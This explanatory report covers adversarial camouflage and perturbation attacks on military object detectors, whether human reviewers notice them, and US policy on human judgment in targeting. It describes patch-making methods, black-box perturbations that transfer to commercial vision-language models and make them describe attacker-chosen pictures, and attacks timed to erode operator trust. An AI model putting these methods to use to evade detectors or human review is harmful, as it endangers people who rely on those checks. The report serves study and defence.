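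Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most robust ImageNet network on the leaderboard is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on them than the best ordinary network. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs, but when Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were still 8.5 points less accurate on average. A robust detector installed to guard against a rare attack will therefore make more mistakes in everyday use.

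Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far current methods would have to be scaled up to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Their projections level off at about 90%, close to their estimate for human raters. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, though better training methods could change this. Invalid pictures explain almost none of the present gap of about 17 points. The network scores 73.7% and people an estimated 90.5% on all attacked pictures, compared with 79.5% and 96.5% when the invalid ones are excluded.

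## Whether people notice patches and perturbations made to fool detectors

An attacker can hide an aircraft from a detector without hiding it from people. A detector is a network that draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives each box a confidence score. The attacker only has to push the aircraft's score below the reporting threshold. A person looking at the same picture may or may not notice the odd pattern on the wing that lowers the score.

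### Patches on aircraft seen from above

Armies traditionally hide equipment under nets, but an aircraft is hard to cover quickly, and its outline may still be recognisable under the net. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020) tested whether a small patch is enough when the aircraft only has to be hidden from an automated detector.

They attacked a version of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, that had been trained on overhead pictures from satellites and Google Earth. They started with a random pattern, pasted it onto the aircraft in about 2,200 pictures, and adjusted it step by step to lower the detector's confidence. They also varied its angle, size and contrast so that it would work under varied conditions. They then tested the resulting pattern, a single one for many types of aircraft, on 850 other pictures.

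Anything that covers part of an aircraft makes it harder to detect, so the team also tested patches of random noise. The table gives average precision, which combines how many aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The detector's results without a patch are set to 100%.

| Patch | Width and height, relative to the aircraft's box | Average precision, noise | Average precision, adversarial |
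|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch covers only 1% of the box around the aircraft. Noise of that size lowered the detector's score by 6 points, while the adversarial pattern lowered it by 62. With the large patch, the detector found almost nothing, but noise of the same size caused half of that drop.

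The team inserted every patch digitally and never put a printed one on an aircraft, although they kept to printable colours and expected a real patch to work about as well. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Du and colleagues used printed patches to reduce an aerial detector's confidence that an object was present by 25% to 85%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports successful physical tests at reduced scale. Its patches can lie next to the target, and they lowered average precision by up to 85.48% even when the attacker did not know the detector. These physical tests support the idea that printed patches can fool aerial detectors, but they don't establish whether patches would work in war.

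### Why strong patches tend to stand out

A patch covers few pixels, so it has to change each of them a lot. In a simple linear model, a patch covering 1% of a picture would have to change each value by 800 levels to match the effect of a perturbation of ε = 8 spread over the whole picture. The scale spans only 255 levels, so even a patch that turned every value from one extreme to the other would achieve only about a third of that effect. Real detectors are not linear, but an attacker with so little space still has good reason to use the strongest contrasts available.

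The pattern also has to survive printing, changing light and a distant camera, all of which wash out faint differences. Colour gives the attacker more freedom, because each pixel's red, green and blue values can be changed separately, whereas in a grey patch they have to rise and fall together.

Adhikari and colleagues tried to make the small patch less conspicuous by penalising colourfulness. The resulting patch was much less effective than the colourful version, and they concluded that colour is important for fooling the detector.

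### Patches that give the vehicle away

A conspicuous patch may be easier to find than the object it hides. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures, and reported that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. Van Etten measured this with a second neural network, trained to find patches pasted into pictures, and did not test human viewers.

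The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on ordinary vehicles and 0.38 on vehicles with patches. The patch detector scored 0.68, which is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score on ordinary vehicles, but that score is a rather mediocre baseline. In an easier test, on satellite pictures with ten patches from earlier studies, a patch detector scored 0.999.

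If every patch is on a vehicle, finding a patch also finds a vehicle, so a defender could run both a vehicle detector and a patch detector and rely on whichever does better. By that measure, only four of the 24 patches left the defender worse off than with no patch. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

The patch detector almost missed two black-and-white patches, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also hid vehicles better than any other patch. Van Etten suspects this happened because the two patches were grey and the detector's training patches were coloured. This can't be the whole explanation, since two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and the detector found all the other grey patches with scores between 0.61 and 0.89.

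The results also cast doubt on how much colour matters. Three pairs of patches matched in size, opacity and objective, but one patch in each pair was grey. In two pairs, the vehicle detector scored the same against both patches, and in the third it scored slightly worse against the grey one. Strong contrast may therefore be enough to fool the detector without bright colours, and the Dutch team's penalty may have weakened their patch in some other way.

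Patch detectors have remained accurate on the types of patch they saw in training, with accuracy ranging from 0.86 to 1.00 in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026). An attacker would try a different type, as the two black-and-white patches show.

### Patterns meant to fool people as well

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, considered the Dutch patches too conspicuous for military use and objected that the larger ones could not be mounted because they extended beyond the aircraft's edges. Their method weakens detection while keeping the patch's colours close to those of the area it covers, as measured by a formula for how different two colours look to people.

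The "imperceptible" patch reduced the detector's average precision on aircraft from almost 100% to 6.71%, compared with 7.27% for a vivid patch, so making its colour difference 34% smaller apparently did not weaken it. But this result took a good deal of tuning and came from five photographs, each with its own patch. Trial runs that gave more weight to matching the colours produced weaker patches. Reducing the colour difference to a third of its earlier value raised average precision from 10.9% to 67.6%, about the same as covering that part of the aircraft with a plain white square. The patches existed only on a computer, and "imperceptible" refers to the colour formula, since no person was asked to look for them.

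Other designers limit their patterns to colours close to those of NATO camouflage netting. These patterns can prevent detection, but sometimes they only lower the detector's confidence or make it report many false objects. Those effects are weaker than hiding a vehicle from the detector, and false reports could draw an operator's attention to the image. A muted palette should in theory look less suspicious, but this needs to be tested with people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which also fixes the palette in advance, explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth and leaves the effect on human observers to controlled studies.

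Clothing that looks natural now seems to fool detectors about as well as conspicuous designs do. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed a T-shirt and trousers that look like ordinary camouflage. In simulated scenes, a detector missed the wearer 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a random camouflage pattern, 73.6% for an earlier natural-looking design, and 97.2% for the best conspicuous pattern, repeated over the whole outfit.

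The simulated success rate fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine. The team also had the clothes made, and in physical tests the clothes worked more than 90% of the time from most angles. The team reports no test with human viewers. Camouflage would hardly surprise anyone at a military base, but people in a shopping street would notice the wearer, even if they did not suspect an attack on a camera.

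*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repaints a vehicle in a photograph to match its surroundings or something else that belongs in the scene. This lowered a detector's average precision by more than 38% on pictures taken from the ground and from above. Human participants compared the method with others for how natural the vehicle looked and how well it matched the intended style, but they were not asked to spot tampering or find the vehicle. The paper calls this kind of realism "stealthiness", although a natural-looking vehicle can still be easy to notice.

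An attacker with access to the camera feed can alter the video directly, without paint or fabric. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf added one faint pattern (ε = 8) to whole frames of video showing military and civilian vehicles. They made the pattern from pictures of only two vehicles, but it typically cut the detector's precision on the seven others by more than 95%. The attack requires full knowledge of the detector and access to the feed, which they call a worst case. They argue that an attack on a system with human operators must also keep the operators from noticing it, and they chose the pattern's strength partly by looking at it themselves.

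### When viewers look for tampering

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested a patch designed to be invisible. It covers 14% of a photograph, but the software puts it where the picture is busy and changes the pixels' brightness but not their basic colour. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, a clean photograph and an altered copy, and answered whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither looked adversarial.

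People identified the altered copy in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch, or about 12 of 280 judgments. With a more ordinary patch, whose pixel values could change by at most 16 levels, they identified it 94.5% of the time. People noticed the new patch far less often even though it had no such limit, so limiting how much each pixel can change is a poor guide to what people notice.

Guessing left or right would have been correct half the time, so the 4.2% means that participants mostly declined to pick either picture. Some may have had a faint suspicion that a forced choice would have revealed, as it did in the experiments with two perturbed copies of one photograph. But a reviewer can also say nothing, and wouldn't have the original for comparison, so the low figure is fairly realistic in that respect.

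The attack itself was less realistic, because Dutta and Zhang computed each patch for one photograph with full knowledge of the network. The network also had to classify the picture, not search it for objects. Printed patches succeeded 70% of the time on average, but the participants judged pictures on a screen, and a pattern that blends into one photograph of a bush may stand out when the camera moves. But the digital patches still succeeded 78.6% to 100% of the time against six automatic defences designed to find or remove patches.

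### Attacks on models that describe pictures

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so an analyst could ask one to describe a photograph instead of running a detector that recognizes only a few kinds of vehicle. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that such a model would instead describe a picture chosen by the attacker. They computed the perturbations on four publicly available image networks and relied on them transferring to commercial models whose weights they could not see.

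The table shows how often the attack worked. The main test used 100 pairs of pictures, and another model judged whether the description resembled the attacker's target.

| Model | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 49% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 69% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 98% | 57% |

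The figures are not very precise: in another run at ε = 16, GPT-6 Luna was fooled 58% of the time rather than 76%. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Grok 4.7. The standard for success is also lenient, since a partial resemblance counts. Only 20% of the time did GPT-6 Astra's description contain every keyword that people had assigned to the target. Still, when the team added two more public models to the four they attacked, the success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose to 73%.

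The attack also worked on overhead pictures, which the team tested only on older models. It succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o, 73% on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Gemini 2.5. Compressing ordinary test pictures as JPEG files did little to protect these models. Heavy "purification", in which an image generator largely redraws the picture, reduced the success rate to 8% or less, but a defender might hesitate to alter a picture needed as evidence.

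Some of the models detected something wrong. OpenAI's o3, an older model that can reason about pictures and zoom in on them, sometimes flagged suspicious marks but still gave an answer that matched the attacker's target.

Zhao and colleagues tested how visible the perturbations were by showing people 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures in random order and asking them to label each one. They averaged the results over ten groups of viewers.

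| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed pictures labelled as perturbed | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean pictures labelled as clean | 98% | 93.1% |

These people knew that some of the pictures were perturbed, and their only task was to find them. They still missed more than half at ε = 16 and almost three quarters at ε = 8. They were also cautious, at least at ε = 16, where they mistook only 2% of the clean pictures for perturbed ones. More suspicious viewers would presumably have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

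False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is perturbed and a reviewer performs as these viewers did. Only about one in 50 of the reviewer's warnings would be correct at ε = 16, and about one in 250 at ε = 8.

In a second test, visibility varied widely between attacks at the same ε. Ten participants saw 40 pictures from four kinds of attack, all at ε = 16. The team told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack but 32% of those from the new attack. Because they had to pick half the pictures, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them in ordinary use. The differences between attacks help explain why observers in an earlier study identified more than 80% of perturbed pictures at ε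 = 8, while Zhao and colleagues' viewers identified 27.4%.

### A larger viewer study

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, criticize how researchers test whether people notice attacks. They found that many papers involve no viewers or rely on automatic measures that predict human judgments poorly. Others include human participants but omit basic precautions, such as calculating the necessary number of participants in advance or checking that participants pay attention.

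The study had 346 participants, who had to pass a colour vision test and show that they understood the task. Participants rated how modified each picture looked, without seeing the original next to it, and the instructions avoided priming them. The study used six attacks that do not limit the change to each pixel but are intended to look natural. Three recolour parts of the picture, and three use an image generator.

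Fazlija and colleagues called an attack imperceptible only if the average rating of its pictures was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, and none of the six attacks met this standard. A modest difference in average ratings is enough to fail, so the result doesn't mean that a viewer would catch any given picture. But it does show that claims of looking natural need testing, and none of the camouflage patterns for aircraft, vehicles or clothing has passed a test like this.

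GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using such a model to screen attacks before recruiting people. The model could also screen pictures for a reviewer, but an attacker could then try to fool it too.

### Seeing the aircraft without a warning

Someone who doesn't notice a patch still sees the aircraft, and lacks only a warning that the detector doesn't see it. Most of these studies nevertheless treat an unnoticed attack as having fooled the human viewer.

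How much it matters whether people notice a patch depends on what they see on the screen. If the picture includes the detector's boxes, the viewer can see that an aircraft has no box and correct the mistake without noticing the patch. If the viewer sees only the picture, nothing reveals that the detector has missed the aircraft. If the operator receives only what the detector has found, as Adhikari and colleagues expect, even a conspicuous patch on a missed aircraft would go unseen.

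Noticing the tampering is most useful when a person checks a sample of the pictures in which the detector found nothing. An analyst who finds an aircraft in one of them but does not notice the patch will probably record an ordinary miss. If the analyst does notice it, they have reason to suspect that the same pattern is hiding aircraft in pictures that nobody has checked. Adhikari and colleagues were working on a tool that would flag possible attacks for an operator to judge, which would give the analyst this warning without relying on them to spot the patch.

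An attacker therefore has to guess whether a person will see the picture. A vivid patch is a good choice if nobody will, but a poor one if somebody might, since it could draw attention to an aircraft that an analyst would otherwise have missed. Paint that matches the surroundings is safer for the attacker and could do more harm, because it may hide both the tampering and the vehicle from the viewer. Fang and colleagues did not ask participants to find the vehicles, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

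The assumption that a person still sees the target is also weakest where a detector is most useful. The vehicles in van Lier and colleagues' videos were 1 to 4.5 kilometres away, and they note that some threats are barely noticeable to the human eye because they are small or camouflaged. An operator watching several such feeds relies on the detector to show where to look. If it misses a tank, the operator may miss both the tank and the perturbation.

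## Which images reach the human reviewer in RAND's hidden-target scenario

A human reviewer can correct a detector only on the images they see. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a military search in which most images never reach the reviewer. They wanted to know whether an enemy could realistically use adversarial attacks to hide something from the US Department of Defense.

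In RAND's scenario, one side has a valuable asset and the other searches for it with cameras, radar and receivers that intercept communications. The searchers have enough people to analyse only a small percentage of what these sensors collect. AI systems therefore scan everything, software combines the detections from the three sources, and people review the positive ones.

The side with the asset can hide it, which causes a false negative, or put out decoys, which cause false positives and waste the reviewers' time. The RAND team tested only hiding and left decoys for later work.

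They also assumed that the attacker has to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle. An attacker who could alter pictures inside the searchers' network could do more destructive things there than fool a detector.

### How much an attacker has to know

The team first tested how much an attack depends on knowledge of the target model. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. When the attacker lacked the network's weights, the team trained a substitute network and relied on attacks against it transferring to the target.

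| What the attacker knows | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. Keeping the model secret raised the network's accuracy under attack by only 10 percentage points. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the network's accuracy was still only 20%.

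The team suspects that the attack transferred so well because CIFAR-10 images are very similar, which made the attacker's substitute model closely resemble the target. The attack could also change every pixel, which a printed patch can't do.

Two defences had serious drawbacks. The defender could train several networks on separate parts of the data and replace one whose weights had leaked. But networks that each had a third of the data scored only 10–12% against the uninformed attacker, worse than the single network. Shuffling the pixels before classification made the attacks much less effective but also cut the network's accuracy by 20%.

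### Printed patches on a Jeep

For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of three detectors and computed patches against each. When they digitally pasted the patches into pictures, detection fell to almost zero.

The printed patches worked only at close range. In footage from about 100 feet, they made detectors detect the Jeep as two objects. From higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch meant to work at real surveillance distances would have to be at least as large as a football field, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle.

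That estimate may understate the attacker's chances. A camera that can show a vehicle from many kilometres away will also show a patch on its roof in more detail. But a detector can sometimes find a vehicle only about a dozen pixels long, and a patch on it would then be two or three pixels wide, too few to hold much of a pattern.

The team also argued that video favours the defender. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would catch the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely because the patch looks nearly the same from one frame to the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer.

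The Jeep test is better evidence about distance than about how often patches succeed. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, one often misclassified the Jeep as a building, and the team did not report a detection rate for the printed patches.

### Ordinary concealment

In radar images, cheap metal corner reflectors show up as bright spots. When the team simulated them on top of vehicles, a detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Average precision recovered to 56% after they retrained the detector on such images. Bright spots are easy to find without AI and could prompt the searchers to send a camera or ask a person to look, so this attack may bring the hidden vehicle to a reviewer's attention.

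With intercepted speech, crude methods beat the adversarial attack. A speaker-recognition system's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% under the adversarial attack, but to 56% when the team added static and to 32% when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. The attack's inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, so this was not a fair test of it. In the team's tests, it fooled that software every time, but only when they fed the sound file directly to the software. After transmission by radio, even unaltered recordings were too noisy for the software to transcribe.

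Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the military than academic research implies, because ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Their conclusion is convincing for radar and for small vehicles filmed from far away, but less so for speech. Ordinary concealment has the further advantage that a net over a tank can also hide it from a person who checks the picture.

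### Eighty vehicles that nobody reviews

A made-up example shows what a successful attack would do to the review. Suppose an army cuts its aerial pictures into 10,000 tiles, 100 of which contain one vehicle each. The detector finds 90 of the vehicles and raises 99 false alarms, so a reviewer gets 189 tiles. A perfect reviewer confirms the 90 vehicles and rejects the 99 false alarms.

Now the enemy puts patches on the vehicles, and the detector finds only 20. The reviewer gets 119 tiles, confirms 20 vehicles and again makes no mistakes. The other 80 vehicles are in the 9,881 tiles that nobody looks at, so a better reviewer or more time per tile would not help.

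The fall from 90 confirmed vehicles to 20 could raise suspicion, but the army can't tell from the flagged tiles alone whether the enemy hid the vehicles or moved them away.

### What a spot check finds

The army could also have someone check a random 5% of the unflagged tiles, or about 494. On average this recovers 4 of the 80 hidden vehicles. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%.

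Finding one missed vehicle exposes the attack only if the analyst notices the patch, because the detector misses 10 vehicles even without an attack. A check of 5% of the images finds at least one of those 10 vehicles 40% of the time. An analyst who sees no patch has to judge from the number of missed vehicles found.

| Missed vehicles found in the 5% check | Chance without an attack | Chance with the attack |
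|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40% | 98% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 91% |
| At least 3 | 1% | 77% |

An army that raises the alarm when its checks find three vehicles the detector missed will catch this attack about three times in four, with few false alarms. It also needs to know how many vehicles the detector normally misses, which it can learn only by running the same checks in quieter times.

Spot checks work much less well for a single asset like the one in RAND's scenario. Checking 5% of the images has a 5% chance of including it. If the asset stays put and the army photographs the area repeatedly, checking a fresh random sample each time, it takes 14 rounds to reach an even chance of finding it and 45 to reach 90%.

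Spot checks matter because defenders can't respond to an attack until they discover it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. They give no typical time for discovering the attack, because that depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check. Once the defenders have an example of the attack, they can retrain the model against it fairly easily, and an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field.

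### Other sensors as a second opinion

A printed patch has no effect on radar, so radar could bring far more of the hidden vehicles to the reviewer than random checks do. Suppose a radar detector in the same example finds 90% of vehicles and raises false alarms on 1% of empty tiles, independently of the camera. Which images reach the reviewer then depends on how the software combines the radar and camera results.

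| Rule for flagging a tile | Vehicles found despite patches | False alarms | Tiles to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20 | 99 | 119 |
| Both sensors agree | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Either sensor | 92 | 197 | 289 |

Flagging a tile when either sensor reports something adds 170 tiles and 72 vehicles to what the reviewer sees, whereas the spot check adds 494 tiles and about 4 vehicles. Requiring both sensors to agree spares the reviewer almost all the false alarms, but an attack on the camera alone can then keep a vehicle from being flagged.

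Real sensors do not fail independently. The RAND team discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensors (a camera, radar and a laser scanner) failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. The team recommend that software keep following an object even when the sensors give conflicting classifications.

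They also suggest running detectors on each picture at several scales. A patch that works at one scale will probably fail at another, so the software could send pictures with conflicting results to a human reviewer, including pictures in which the main detector had found nothing.

### Decoys and the length of the queue

In the reverse attack, the enemy leaves the 100 vehicles as they are and puts 500 decoys in tiles that the detector had not flagged. If the detector flags 90% of the decoys, the reviewer gets 450 more tiles, which raises the total from 189 to 639, and the share with a real vehicle falls from 48% to 14%.

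A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each tile needs about half an hour for the original 189. If the reviewer still has only half an hour for 639 tiles, that leaves about three seconds for each. A reviewer who keeps to ten seconds will get through 189 of them and, if the order is random, confirm about 27 of the 90 vehicles that the detector found. The decoys would do almost as much damage as the patches, which left 20, even if the reviewer recognised every decoy at once.

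Decoys that also fool people would do more harm, since the army might fire at them. But Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys have a weakness hidden vehicles lack, because the defenders can immediately retrain the detector using every decoy a reviewer recognises as a labelled example.

### Attacks on the reviewer's trust

The RAND team expect that enough false positives could force the searchers to ignore their AI system altogether. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia, a US national laboratory, likewise warn in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers may erode trust in a system by flooding it with false positives.

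An attacker can also choose which errors to cause. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li, Chiang and Yin, 2023) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. Attacks on the AI reduced people's trust and reliance most when they targeted tasks where people were confident of their own answer, presumably because people recognise bad advice most easily when they already know the answer. The researchers also designed a method that estimates a person's current trust and uses it to time the attacks. In their evaluations, this method was more effective for the attacker than the other strategies they tried.

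Such an attack might make the detector flag obviously empty fields in aerial pictures. These errors are harmless in themselves because anyone can reject them, but they could lead the reviewer to distrust the detector. When it then correctly flags a blurred shape under trees, the reviewer may dismiss the detection as another mistake. If the reviewer rejected a fifth of the 90 correct detections for this reason, the army would miss 18 vehicles that its detector had found.

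A reviewer who accepts everything the detector flags would make the opposite mistake and let false alarms through. The safeguard depends on the reviewer trusting the detector about as much as its reliability warrants, and an attacker can change that reliability from one day to the next.

### What has changed since 2022

Attackers now need less knowledge of the target. Zhao and colleagues' attacks on commercial models worked without access to the weights, which suggests that the transfer in RAND's small experiment was not limited to tiny images. But those attacks altered digital files, and RAND's objection about distance still applies to physical attacks.

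The digital route that RAND set aside has received more attention. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, says camouflage and deception could be used to attack the Air Force's AI, but suggests that attacks on software and networks may be an even larger risk. Smith and Ingram agree that many academic attacks may fail in the field and that an intruder in the network often has easier options. The intruder could delete a detection before it reached the reviewer, without an adversarial pattern.

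AI may also be taking on more of the search for targets. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

### How much protection the review gives

Human review works well against false alarms. In the example without an attack, 99 of the 189 flagged tiles contain no vehicle, so an army that acted on the detector alone would be wrong more than half the time. A person with ten seconds per tile would catch most of these errors, because what fools a detector usually doesn't fool someone with time to look. People are also well placed to discover that an attack is under way. Zhang and colleagues recommend having staff watch for unusual patterns of failure as a further layer of detection.

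The opposing case starts from RAND's premise that there is far more material than people can analyse. At ten seconds a tile, one person would need almost 28 hours to check all 10,000. The army uses a detector to avoid this work, so it can't also count on people to see what the detector missed. Working faster would make the review less reliable, as three seconds per tile is closer to a glance than to a review. In some battles there may be no reviewer at all. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the US military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It argues for emphasising instead the judgment of the person who authorises force before the weapon is deployed.

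A reviewer who rushes through a large volume of images will still reject many false alarms. But a reviewer who sees only the flagged tiles cannot catch hidden targets, however much time they have. Catching those requires spot checks and other sensors, which take extra staff time that an army may be reluctant to commit while nothing seems wrong.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so it does not require a human in the loop. Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

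A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and does not need this approval. The software may still find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and rank those already selected. A reviewer who chooses from the 119 flagged tiles would therefore meet the condition, even though the detector had already left out 80 vehicles. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it might not apply to a system that only searches images. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

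The 2023 directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that testing "will ensure" this, which no test can do against an enemy who is free to change tactics. The 2023 version also requires AI in weapons to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and developers must show that they can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, which RAND's response to a discovered attack would require.

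The directive lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, but it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Unintended engagements are attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to target, so this definition emphasises false positives. That priority is reasonable, because firing on the wrong people is usually worse than missing a truck, but it gives developers less reason to measure how many targets the system never shows the operator.

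A newer text may already have replaced the 2023 directive. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

Congress may also write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by a Senate committee in June, that would require human judgment, testing against adaptive adversaries, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. The targeting records would help investigators after a mistaken strike, but they would not reveal a vehicle that the system never selected. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for testing against adaptive adversaries, but the department's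 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

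## Marines under a cardboard box and Russian trucks painted in stripes

An attacker can fool a detector without computing anything. Eight US Marines got past a person detector that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing, using, among other things, a cardboard box and a fir tree. The defence analyst Paul Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it.

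The detector, part of a programme called Squad X, was meant to warn a squad when people approached in a city. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the DARPA official Phil Root turned the exercise into a game, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

According to Root, the detector missed all eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

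This anecdote comes from one official's memory, and no data from the test seem to be public. Its main weakness is that it includes no comparison with Marines who walked up to the robot undisguised that day. A detector that never found anybody would have produced the same result. The small number of Marines matters less. A detector that missed 70% of people would miss eight in a row only about 6% of the time, so this one was probably very bad at spotting the disguised Marines. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then.

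### Why the Marines did not need a gradient

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, in which a model has to interpret data unlike the data it was trained on. Researchers call such data "out of distribution". If everyone in the training data is upright and walking, a network can get every training example right by relying on an upright shape and moving legs. It has no examples of tumbling people from which to learn that they are people too.

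The Marines had no access to the network's weights, but they knew what was in its training data. If the same squad took part on all seven days, as the story implies, they had supplied that data themselves and only had to think of something they had not done that week.

The Marines' cardboard box replaced nearly the whole person in the camera's picture, so the change didn't have to be precise. A faint perturbation has to be computed because its tiny changes work only when they add up. The box still fits the broad definition of an adversarial example because the Marines altered the input on purpose.

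A human reviewer would find some of the disguises easier to see through than others. Anyone would recognise a somersaulting Marine, because he is in full view. But a still photograph of Marines hidden under a cardboard box shows only the box, and a person would probably call it a box too. The box's movement across open ground reveals the Marines, because people know that boxes and fir trees don't move that way. A reviewer who gets a single frame can't use that knowledge.

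### The stripes and the drones they are meant to confuse

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks covered in black-and-white or green-and-white stripes began to circulate. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), an article on the military news site The War Zone, describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks. One has mostly straight stripes like a zebra's, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the patterns the British navy painted on ships from 1917.

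Russian military bloggers say the paint is meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, particularly the Hornet (Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, 2026, reposted from France 24). The Hornet is an American-made polystyrene attack drone that costs about $6,000 and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kg. Its manufacturer discloses little about it, so Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, pieced together a description from press reports and Russian studies of wreckage.

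The Hornet usually flies along a road at a height of up to 200 metres. Its software detects vehicles in the video and shows the operator their types, and the operator decides which one to attack. The drone can lock onto the target from 300 to 500 metres away and steer itself into it. Jamming the radio link at that stage has little effect, because the drone no longer needs instructions.

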